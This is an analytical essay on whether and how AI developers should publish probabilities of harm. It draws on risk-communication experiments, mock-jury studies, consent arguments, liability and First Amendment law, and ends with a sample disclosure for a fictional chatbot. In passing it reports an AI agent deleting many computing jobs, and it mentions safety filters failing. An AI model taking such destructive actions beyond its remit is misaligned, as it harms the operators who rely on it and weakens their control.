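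Anthropic has no table of definitions for "low" and "very low". If people read these terms as patients read "rare", they may think a "very low" risk of catastrophe is several per cent or more, when Anthropic may mean something much smaller. A company with a small, well-supported estimate might therefore look safer if it published the number. But people also tend to give lower estimates for severe side effects than for mild ones described with the same word, so "very low" might suggest a smaller chance for a catastrophe than for a minor harm.

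Readers may see little difference between the two grades. When 1,003 people estimated how many of 10,000 patients would have a side effect, changing the adverb attached to a word for low risk barely changed their estimates.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

A company might publish a number but leave out the range around it, for fear of looking incompetent. This fear seems mostly unfounded, judging by five experiments with 5,780 people that van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, describe. In the first, 1,122 people read about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some of those who read about unemployment saw only an estimate of 1,484,000 people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a vague caveat that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".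 Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 7:

| Average rating, all topics | Estimate only | With a range | With a vague caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

Trust was slightly lower with the range, but the difference could be due to chance. The caveat lowered trust in the number by one point, although it contained less information. Across the first four experiments, the range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, which is small, and the caveat reduced it by 0.55. Trust in the source fell by 0.03 with the range and 0.21 with the caveat.

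The fifth experiment involved 1,531 readers of a real article on the BBC News website. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly less certain, but did not measurably reduce trust in it or in the statisticians.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a 7-point scale, and adding a vague caveat lowered it by 0.26. Only the caveat significantly reduced trust in the source, by 0.12 points.

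A second study, with 2,309 British people, included a forecast of 591 deaths a day in the coming week. Such a forecast is closer to one about AI than an unemployment rate is. Giving a range of 371 to 1,081 did not significantly reduce trust in the number or its source. But Kerr and colleagues also cite an experiment in which giving a range for predicted COVID-19 deaths lowered people's trust in scientists.

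Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 studies in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Most of the studies used fictitious communicators, though, and people may be less forgiving of a real company that profits from the product. The effect may also depend on the kind of uncertainty. In *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) found that admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility by 0.09 standard deviations, while admitting a lack of consensus had an effect of −0.12. Anthropic, for example, wrote that it had no consensus on the likelihood of harm from automated research.

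It is also unclear how much people's existing opinions affect their reactions to uncertainty. Attitudes to immigration did not change how van der Bles and colleagues' participants reacted to uncertainty about migration figures. But *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) found that reactions varied with whether the evidence fitted people's beliefs. People who already fear AI and people who dismiss the danger may therefore react differently to the same range of probabilities.

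When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around an unemployment figure, it made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the figure was. This is more worrying than some loss of trust, which is appropriate when a number is uncertain. AI risk estimates can be uncertain by a factor of ten or more. If readers treat them much like unemployment figures, they will trust them too much, even if the company has honestly published the range.

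In another experiment, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. Including the range did not significantly reduce trust in the number, but giving the range alone reduced it by about half a point. A developer that publishes a range such as "between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000" should therefore probably add its best guess.

A company that states its uncertainty early may also lose less trust if it later has bad news. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment by Batteux and colleagues in which people learned that a COVID-19 vaccine worked less well than a government representative had said. Trust in the representative fell less if the first message had mentioned uncertainty. Anthropic raised two of its risk grades within months, so other developers will probably have to revise their estimates too.

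### Headlines and messages about AI

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three experiments with 10,800 people. The experiments tested whether extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing, as some critics argue. Participants saw headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them much more to begin with.

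This is fairly strong evidence that publishing a probability of catastrophe would not make readers forget about a chatbot that encourages suicidal users. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the evidence doesn't settle whether a focus on catastrophe affects research funding or what regulators work on.

Messages about familiar harms may still be more persuasive. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, reports that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group, and the research is about how to mobilise the public. The aim of disclosure is instead to help people judge a risk accurately, which for some risks might mean worrying less.

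Both studies are about attitudes, but a worried person may still use a chatbot every day. To find out whether disclosure changes use, a developer could show a random group of users a notice such as "this model encourages emotional reliance in about 32 of every 100,000 replies". It could then compare how much that group and other users relied on the chatbot over the following months.

### Mock juries and written risk analyses

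Companies may worry more about juries than about readers. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages, on top of compensation, after six people were badly burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. An internal memo had valued the deaths from fuel fires at about $2.40 per vehicle, while moving the fuel tank to prevent them would have cost $8.59.

Viscusi, in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, a law review article from 2000, tested whether such an analysis in itself makes jurors harsher. The 489 participants, all eligible for jury service, read about a carmaker that had declined to spend $40 million on a design change that would have prevented ten expected deaths. In some versions the company had weighed the cost against the lives. Participants decided whether to award punitive damages, and how much. Viscusi's *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015) gives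 the results along with those of a follow-up with 206 people, shown in the last two rows:

| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Valued each life at $800,000, based on court awards | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Valued each life at $3 million, as the government did | No lower | $10 million |
| Ignored an engineer's analysis | 89% | $3 million |
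| Explained how similar analyses had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

People were no more likely to punish a company that had done an analysis, but they usually punished it more heavily. The company that used the government's figure of $3 million per life fared worst, even though it had followed the regulator's method. At that figure, ten lives were worth $30 million, less than the $40 million cost of the change. Viscusi suspects that the $3 million served as an anchor, and that people felt they had to go well above it to send a message.

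The participants may have been right to question the $3 million figure. The US Department of Transportation later valued a life at $9.1 million. At that value, saving ten lives would be worth $91 million, and the design change would be well worth its cost.

In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun replied that the result was unsurprising after the controversy over the Ford Pinto, a car for which Ford had rejected an $11 safety change because of a similar calculation. Vidmar's *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform* (2004) was much more critical of a book of jury experiments to which Viscusi contributed. Exxon, which was fighting a $5 billion punitive award, had largely funded the research. The imaginary trials were very short, left out the defendant's arguments and mostly gave information favouring the plaintiff.

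Vidmar notes that real punitive awards are infrequent. Florida's state courts made about 23 a year between 1989 and 1998, and about 7% of those concerned defective products. These figures suggest that an award is unlikely, but they don't show how large it would be once a jury had read a damaging memo. Viscusi's participants answered individually, without deliberating as a jury would. Viscusi also ran the follow-up, so it was not an independent replication.

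Viscusi thinks verdicts like the one in 1999 led carmakers to stop writing things down. General Motors told its staff to avoid the word "defect". In 2014 it recalled cars with faulty ignition switches that had caused 13 documented deaths, and its 315-page investigation report mentioned no safety study of the switch. This fits Viscusi's explanation, but a company may avoid frank discussion of safety for many other reasons.

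None of the experiments tested a probability alone, which is their most important limitation for an AI company deciding whether to record one. Each analysis included a monetary value for human lives, and in most versions the company used the analysis to justify leaving a danger in place. People might be much less angry at a company that wrote "we estimate a 2% chance a year that this agent damages a customer's systems," especially if it then fixed the problem.

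Doing no analysis also protected a company poorly, since 85% of participants wanted to punish the company that had done none. The company that fared best had made safety improvements as a result of its analyses. So it seems sensible to record what was done about a risk along with its probability. Still, median awards of $3.5 million and $10 million instead of $1 million would give a company's lawyers a reason to advise against any written analysis. Viscusi proposes legal protection for sound analyses. The experiments don't show how jurors would treat a company that had published its estimate before anyone was hurt, when customers could still have acted on the warning.

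## The case for and against mandatory public disclosure

Whether the law should make AI developers publish probabilities of harm depends partly on what a company owes the people it puts at risk, which no experiment can settle. It also depends on practical questions, such as whether companies would stop estimating risks if they had to publish the results.

### Consent to an imposed risk

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a family in a taxi approaching a bridge that has started to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, deciding whether to release a new model, except that the driver asks the passengers first.

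The comparison suggests an argument for disclosure:

1. Releasing a very powerful model may impose a serious risk on people who have not agreed to it.
2. A company may impose such a risk only if those people consent, at least collectively.
3. People cannot consent to a risk they know nothing about.
4. So developers should tell the public how large they think the risk is.

The second premise is the most controversial. If everyone had to consent individually, one person could veto any large project. But the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström cites, argues that anything less is not informed consent, because individuals cannot opt out. Häggström settles for democratic consent, which would require elections centred on AI risk and voters who understand it. A confidential report to a regulator would not give voters that understanding, so this argument supports public disclosure specifically.

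Häggström also concedes that there are no reliable probabilities for a catastrophe caused by a new model. This weakens the argument less than it might seem, because if the driver did not know whether the chance of a crash was 1% or 20%, the passengers would have even more reason to want to be told.

A probability for a single release could still mislead people. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of human extinction from continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. Developers should therefore also give the combined risk from all their releases over a year.

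The argument from consent is much stronger for victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack, who may never have used a chatbot, than for people who chose to use one, can stop, and face only small harms.

### What developers know and other people need

Developers have the best evidence about their models and a financial reason to withhold what is unfavourable. If people need that evidence to make decisions, someone has to make developers share it. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, similarly argues that large technology companies "gatekeep" information about AI and that transparency laws can break their monopoly on it. This argument is convincing for rates of misbehaviour, since outsiders cannot check their own estimates without the company's data, but less so for the probability of human extinction, because nobody has shown that developers forecast it better than anyone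 else.

Insurers, investors and legislators also need figures they can compare. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found that companies' safety results were often too vague to inform policy and did not follow standard methods. They also found that companies rarely tested a model both with and without its safeguards.

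Suppose two models each answer one in 1,000 dangerous questions when their filters are on. With the filters off, the first answers two in 1,000 and the second answers 400 in 1,000. An insurer should charge much more to cover the second, because filters sometimes fail, as Anthropic's did for its contractors. If the models' developers published only the rates with filters on, the models would look equally safe.

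Such comparisons work only if companies measure the same thing, so a disclosure law would have to set common definitions and test methods, which would need updating as models change.

Another reason to publish a prediction is that people can score it later. A company that keeps its forecasts private can forget the bad ones, which is why OpenAI's researchers registered theirs before looking at the outcomes. A company could also make scoring possible by giving a sealed forecast to someone else and revealing it afterwards, but users could not act on it in the meantime. The argument gives little reason to publish probabilities of catastrophe, because nobody is likely to be able to score them.

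Finally, a company can withdraw whatever it discloses voluntarily, and competition gives it a reason to. A company that admits to a 1% chance of disaster looks more dangerous than a rival that publishes nothing, even if the rival's models are worse. A law that applied to both would remove this disadvantage.

Companies have responded differently to California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries without apparent difficulty. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law.

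Mandatory disclosure can also discourage companies from publishing more than the law requires. Anthropic described how one of its agents deleted a large number of computing jobs, although no law specifically required that account. If a law listed exactly what to publish, company lawyers might advise leaving out everything else. This is a good reason to keep the required list short and leave room for voluntary reports, but not a good reason to abandon the requirement.

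### False precision and gaming

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to extinction forecasts also applies to publishing them. On this argument, nobody can justify the number, and publishing it will mislead readers because they will treat it as a measurement. The experiments on unemployment figures support the claim about readers, who barely noticed when researchers doubled the range.

However, a company that publishes no number usually publishes a word such as "rare" instead, which people misread even more badly than numbers. The objection is strong against a single number but much weaker against a range published with reasons. If a company's experts cannot agree on a range, the company could publish the spread of their individual estimates, such as "Our ten experts gave answers from one in 100,000 to one in 50." This would accurately report the experts' views even if all ten were wrong.

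Companies could also try the risk hacking that worried Gasiola and colleagues. Suppose a law requires disclosure of any release with more than a 1% chance of causing a major accident. A company could replace one large annual release with 12 monthly updates, each with a 0.1% chance. The total chance for the year would be about 1.2%, but no update would exceed the threshold. American factories could similarly exploit the threshold for reporting chemicals.

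A law can prevent this trick by specifying the exposure, such as all releases in a year. It is harder to stop a company from using a lenient grader that misses half the misbehaviour, because an auditor would have to regrade a sample of the conversations. Some gaming would remain, but companies can game voluntary figures at least as easily.

### Fear of liability

A company's written estimate is evidence that it knew about a danger. If juries punish companies for knowing, the companies will prefer not to know, and a disclosure law could leave everyone less informed. Viscusi's mock-jury experiments give this argument some support.

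AI companies have recent reasons to worry about lawsuits. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announces a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of "knowingly" developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. In the same month, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), a coalition of consumer and online safety groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development. An internal memo giving a 5% chance of a break-in would help a plaintiff trying to prove that a company acted knowingly.

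Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that good records can instead protect a careful company. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough documentation can significantly reduce liability. American courts also do not excuse a company just because its competitors are equally careless. In 1932 a court found a tugboat owner at fault for not having a working radio receiver on board, although tugs commonly went without one.

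The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later expressed the test for negligence as a formula. A company is negligent if it fails to take a precaution when

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose a fix costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million. If the probability of that loss is 2%, the expected loss is $2 million and the company is negligent if it skips the fix. If the probability is 0.5%, the expected loss is $500,000 and it is not.

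A written estimate could therefore decide the case. It would help a company that acted on it and hurt one that ignored it, which seems right. But if a company never made an estimate, the plaintiff would have to prove *P* without the company's documents. Kierans and colleagues describe how Japanese nuclear governance before Fukushima encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, and AI companies could also avoid learning about their risks.

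A law can force companies to estimate risks, but it cannot ensure that the estimates are honest, so there is a case for combining it with the legal protection Viscusi proposes for sound analyses. The protection should cover only the estimate. If a company estimated a 2% risk and did nothing about it, a court should still be able to hold the company liable for failing to act.

### Whether SB 53 makes silence safer

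California's SB 53 may create a similar problem. It bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company's lawyers might tell staff to avoid the subject in interviews and blog posts. If a researcher said "I think there's a 10% chance this goes terribly wrong," a prosecutor could compare that statement with the company's official assessment.

One answer is that large developers cannot stay completely silent, because they must still publish their frameworks and assessment summaries. The law also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a carefully reasoned estimate that turns out to be wrong should be protected.

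These answers do not fully remove the worry. Companies can use words such as "low" in the required documents, and the law does not require anyone to give interviews. Lawyers may also prefer silence to having to prove good faith. The ban probably discourages precise statements more than vague ones, which are harder to prove false. Requiring a range in the official documents would reduce the advantage of being vague. Legislators could also state explicitly that an employee's personal forecast is not a statement by the company. There is no good evidence yet on whether SB 53 has made AI companies say less.

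### Attackers, rivals and public alarm

Publishing a safeguard's failure rate could help someone defeat it, and more detailed figures would help more. An attacker learns little if a company reports that its filters miss one dangerous question in 1,000. But if the company reports that they miss one in 100,000 about chemistry and one in 500 about biology, the attacker learns to try biology first. Developers should give the detailed figures to a regulator and publish a combined figure, or no figure if even that would help an attacker.

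Keeping information from rivals is a weaker reason for secrecy. In the AB 2013 case, xAI argued that its training data was a trade secret and that forcing it to publish a summary would take its property without compensation. Mondaq reports that the judge, Jesus Bernal, accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's arguments too general. Rivals would probably learn less from a misbehaviour rate than from a description of training data, since knowing that a chatbot harasses users once in 10,000 replies would not show them how to build a better one.

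The remaining worry is that the public would panic or feel falsely reassured. Panic seems the lesser danger, because warnings about catastrophe did not distract people from present harms and honest ranges reduce trust only slightly. False reassurance is more serious, because people can mistake a low rate for the uses a company tested for a low rate across every use. They might also switch from a chatbot with a published rate to one from a small developer that the law does not cover. A disclosure should therefore state what nobody has tested, and the law should cover every developer with many users.

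### Compelled speech in American law

In the United States, a law that makes a company publish information regulates its speech, so the company can challenge it under the First Amendment. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards that judges may apply. The outcome often depends on which one they choose:

- Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.
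- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary.
- *Zauderer* review, named after a 1985 case, is the most lenient. It applies to commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", and most laws survive.

Courts have become less willing to use the lenient standard. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, used it to uphold a warning about radiation from mobile phones. But courts have since rejected cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the risk. Scientists disagree much more about whether AI will cause human extinction.

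The most relevant ruling so far is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* (9 November 2026), in which the Ninth Circuit considered two California laws that require large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions and their financial risks from climate change. The last column below is an inference about AI, on which the court did not rule.

| What companies had to report | Ruling | Closest equivalent for AI |
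|---|---|---|
| Emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy | Probably constitutional | Measured misbehaviour by the developer's own models |
| Emissions by suppliers, customers and others | Probably unconstitutional | Harm that depends on what users and other companies do |
| Financial risks from climate change | Probably unconstitutional | The probability of a catastrophe |

According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the Ninth Circuit majority compared a company's own emissions data to "product warnings in capital markets". It also credited studies finding that mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%. California had no such evidence for reporting other companies' emissions. Nobody has comparable evidence for AI disclosure yet, so a state that wants to defend a disclosure law should probably run a pilot first.

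The judges objected to the financial risk reports partly because the reports required predictions. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have had to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputation, and say how climate change should affect their plans. A forecast of a chatbot's misbehaviour is also a prediction, but it concerns the company's own product and does not require an opinion about policy, so requiring one might survive a legal challenge. A required probability of extinction looks much more vulnerable.

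None of this is settled, because the ruling was 2–1 and decided only which claims were likely to succeed. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* reports that the dissenting judge, Mark Bennett, would have blocked all the emissions reporting, reasoning that information does not become commercial speech just because investors find it useful. In a March brief to the Supreme Court, xAI (2026) similarly argued that the Ninth Circuit's approach has "no limiting principle".

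The same appeals court is now considering xAI's challenge to AB 2013. In March, Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny and refused to block the law. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the appeal judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case at a hearing on 18 November. They had not published a decision by 28 November. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could also threaten SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The Ninth Circuit's rulings do not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, but judges there might follow its reasoning.

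Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require companies to disclose facts tied to a product rather than judgements. Legislators should also put measured rates and predictions of catastrophe in separate provisions, so that one can survive if a court strikes down the other. For the predictions, the state could collect the evidence confidentially and publish its own estimate. Companies would then not have to publish a probability they disagreed with, though they might still object to handing over the evidence.

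### Regulators and insurers as alternatives

Bowen and colleagues recommend giving approved government bodies full results from tests with and without safeguards, and setting minimum standards for what companies tell the public. This approach suits information that could help attackers. The European Union's code of practice already works roughly this way.

When companies report to a regulator confidentially, the public cannot tell whether the regulator is doing its job. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* describes a lawsuit in which a nonprofit accuses the Trump administration of withholding information about a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for advanced AI. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing how many reports it received, how many it rejected and what it made companies change.

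A government could also leave risk estimates to the companies and make them pay for the harm their systems cause. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, Tsalidis (2026) proposes that developers be strictly liable for catastrophes caused by their most powerful systems, as people are for other extremely dangerous activities. Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove that the company was careless, so the company gains little by staying ignorant of a risk and has a reason to look for harms that nobody has named.

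If the law also required insurance, premiums would provide a rough public estimate of risk. An insurer that charged $20 million a year for $1 billion of cover would presumably put the annual chance of paying the full amount below 2%, since the premium also has to cover smaller claims, expenses and profit.

Strict liability works badly for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it has and nobody could sue after human extinction. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a one in 1,000 annual risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the company's expected payment is at most $100 million, or 1% of that. American nuclear law has a similar gap. Kierans and colleagues point out that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for an accident without limiting the damage an accident could do.

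### Six designs compared

| Design | Harms it fits best | Who can check it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One public number | Countable | Anyone, if the company also publishes exposure | Readers miss the uncertainty, and companies choose a flattering unit |
| A range with reasons and confidence | Named but uncounted, including catastrophes | Experts can check the reasons, but rarely the result | Companies make the range too wide to be useful or too narrow to be honest |
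| Predicted misbehaviour rates, scored after release | Countable | An auditor with a sample of real conversations | Graders are lenient, and nobody measures what happens after the reply |
| Confidential report with a public summary | Named but uncounted, especially if details help attackers | The regulator | The regulator is weak or too close to the companies |
| Legal protection for candid estimates | Countable or named but uncounted | A court, after someone sues | A company that ignored a known danger escapes liability |
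| Strict liability with insurance | Countable or unnamed, if the company can pay | Insurers beforehand and courts afterwards | The loss exceeds the company's assets, or victims cannot prove the cause |

Most of these designs can be combined. Scored rates and confidential reports work particularly well together, because the rates cover common misbehaviour and the reports cover rare dangers that are risky to describe in public. The single number is worth avoiding, because adding a range takes almost no effort.

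### A disclosure for an imaginary chatbot

Suppose a company called Marlow releases a chatbot on 1 March 2027. One entry in its public disclosure might look like this:

| Item | What Marlow publishes |
|---|---|
| Misbehaviour | Telling a user to stop or change a prescribed medicine without suggesting a doctor or pharmacist |
| Predicted rate | 20 per 100,000 replies |
| Range | 8 to 50 per 100,000, with 90% confidence |
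| Exposure | 2 billion replies in the first 90 days, implying about 400,000 such replies (160,000 to 1 million) |
| People most exposed | Users asking about medicines, who receive 2% of all replies; about 1% of the replies they get to these questions will misbehave |
| Evidence | A replay of 500,000 past conversations, with 100 bad replies |
| Resulting injuries | No estimate, because Marlow does not know how often users follow the advice |
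| Untested uses | Voice calls, uploaded files, users under 18, and languages other than English and Spanish |
| Unlisted problems | A 30% chance that Marlow will have to add a new kind of serious misbehaviour to its list within a year |
| Scoring | An auditor will apply the same grader to 1 million random replies from the first 90 days and publish the result by 30 June 2027 |

With 100 bad replies in the replay, chance alone would give a range of only about 16 to 24 per 100,000. Marlow widens this to a factor of 2.5 in either direction because about 90% of its past forecasts were that close. The wider range accounts for errors that a larger replay would not fix, such as differences between the simulation and the live product.

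If the prediction is right, the auditor can expect to find about 200 bad replies in the million, enough to measure the rate to within about 14%. The auditor should have people check some of the grader's decisions, including replies it passed, and use only conversations that users have agreed to share.

Marlow could avoid ever being wrong by publishing an enormous range, so the score should penalise width. For a 90% range, statisticians can use

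score = width + 20 × distance by which the result falls outside the range,

where a lower score is better. Measured in logs to base 10, Marlow's range of 8 to 50 has a width of 0.80, and a range of 1 to 400 has a width of 2.60. If the real rate turns out to be 25, these widths are the scores. If it is 60, Marlow's range misses by 0.08 and scores about 2.4, still slightly better than the wide range that included the result. If it is 100, Marlow scores about 6.8 and would have done better to admit more uncertainty.

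A 90% range should miss one time in ten, so one miss would not show that Marlow's ranges were too narrow. Six or more misses in 20 unrelated forecasts would be strong evidence that they were, because that would happen only about 1% of the time if the ranges were right.

The 30% chance of an unlisted problem is a guess, based on little more than how often new drugs turn out to have safety problems. One release would provide almost no evidence of whether the estimate was accurate. But if 20 developers each gave 30% and the estimate was accurate, about six would have to add to their lists within a year. If 15 did, the next disclosures should give a much higher figure.
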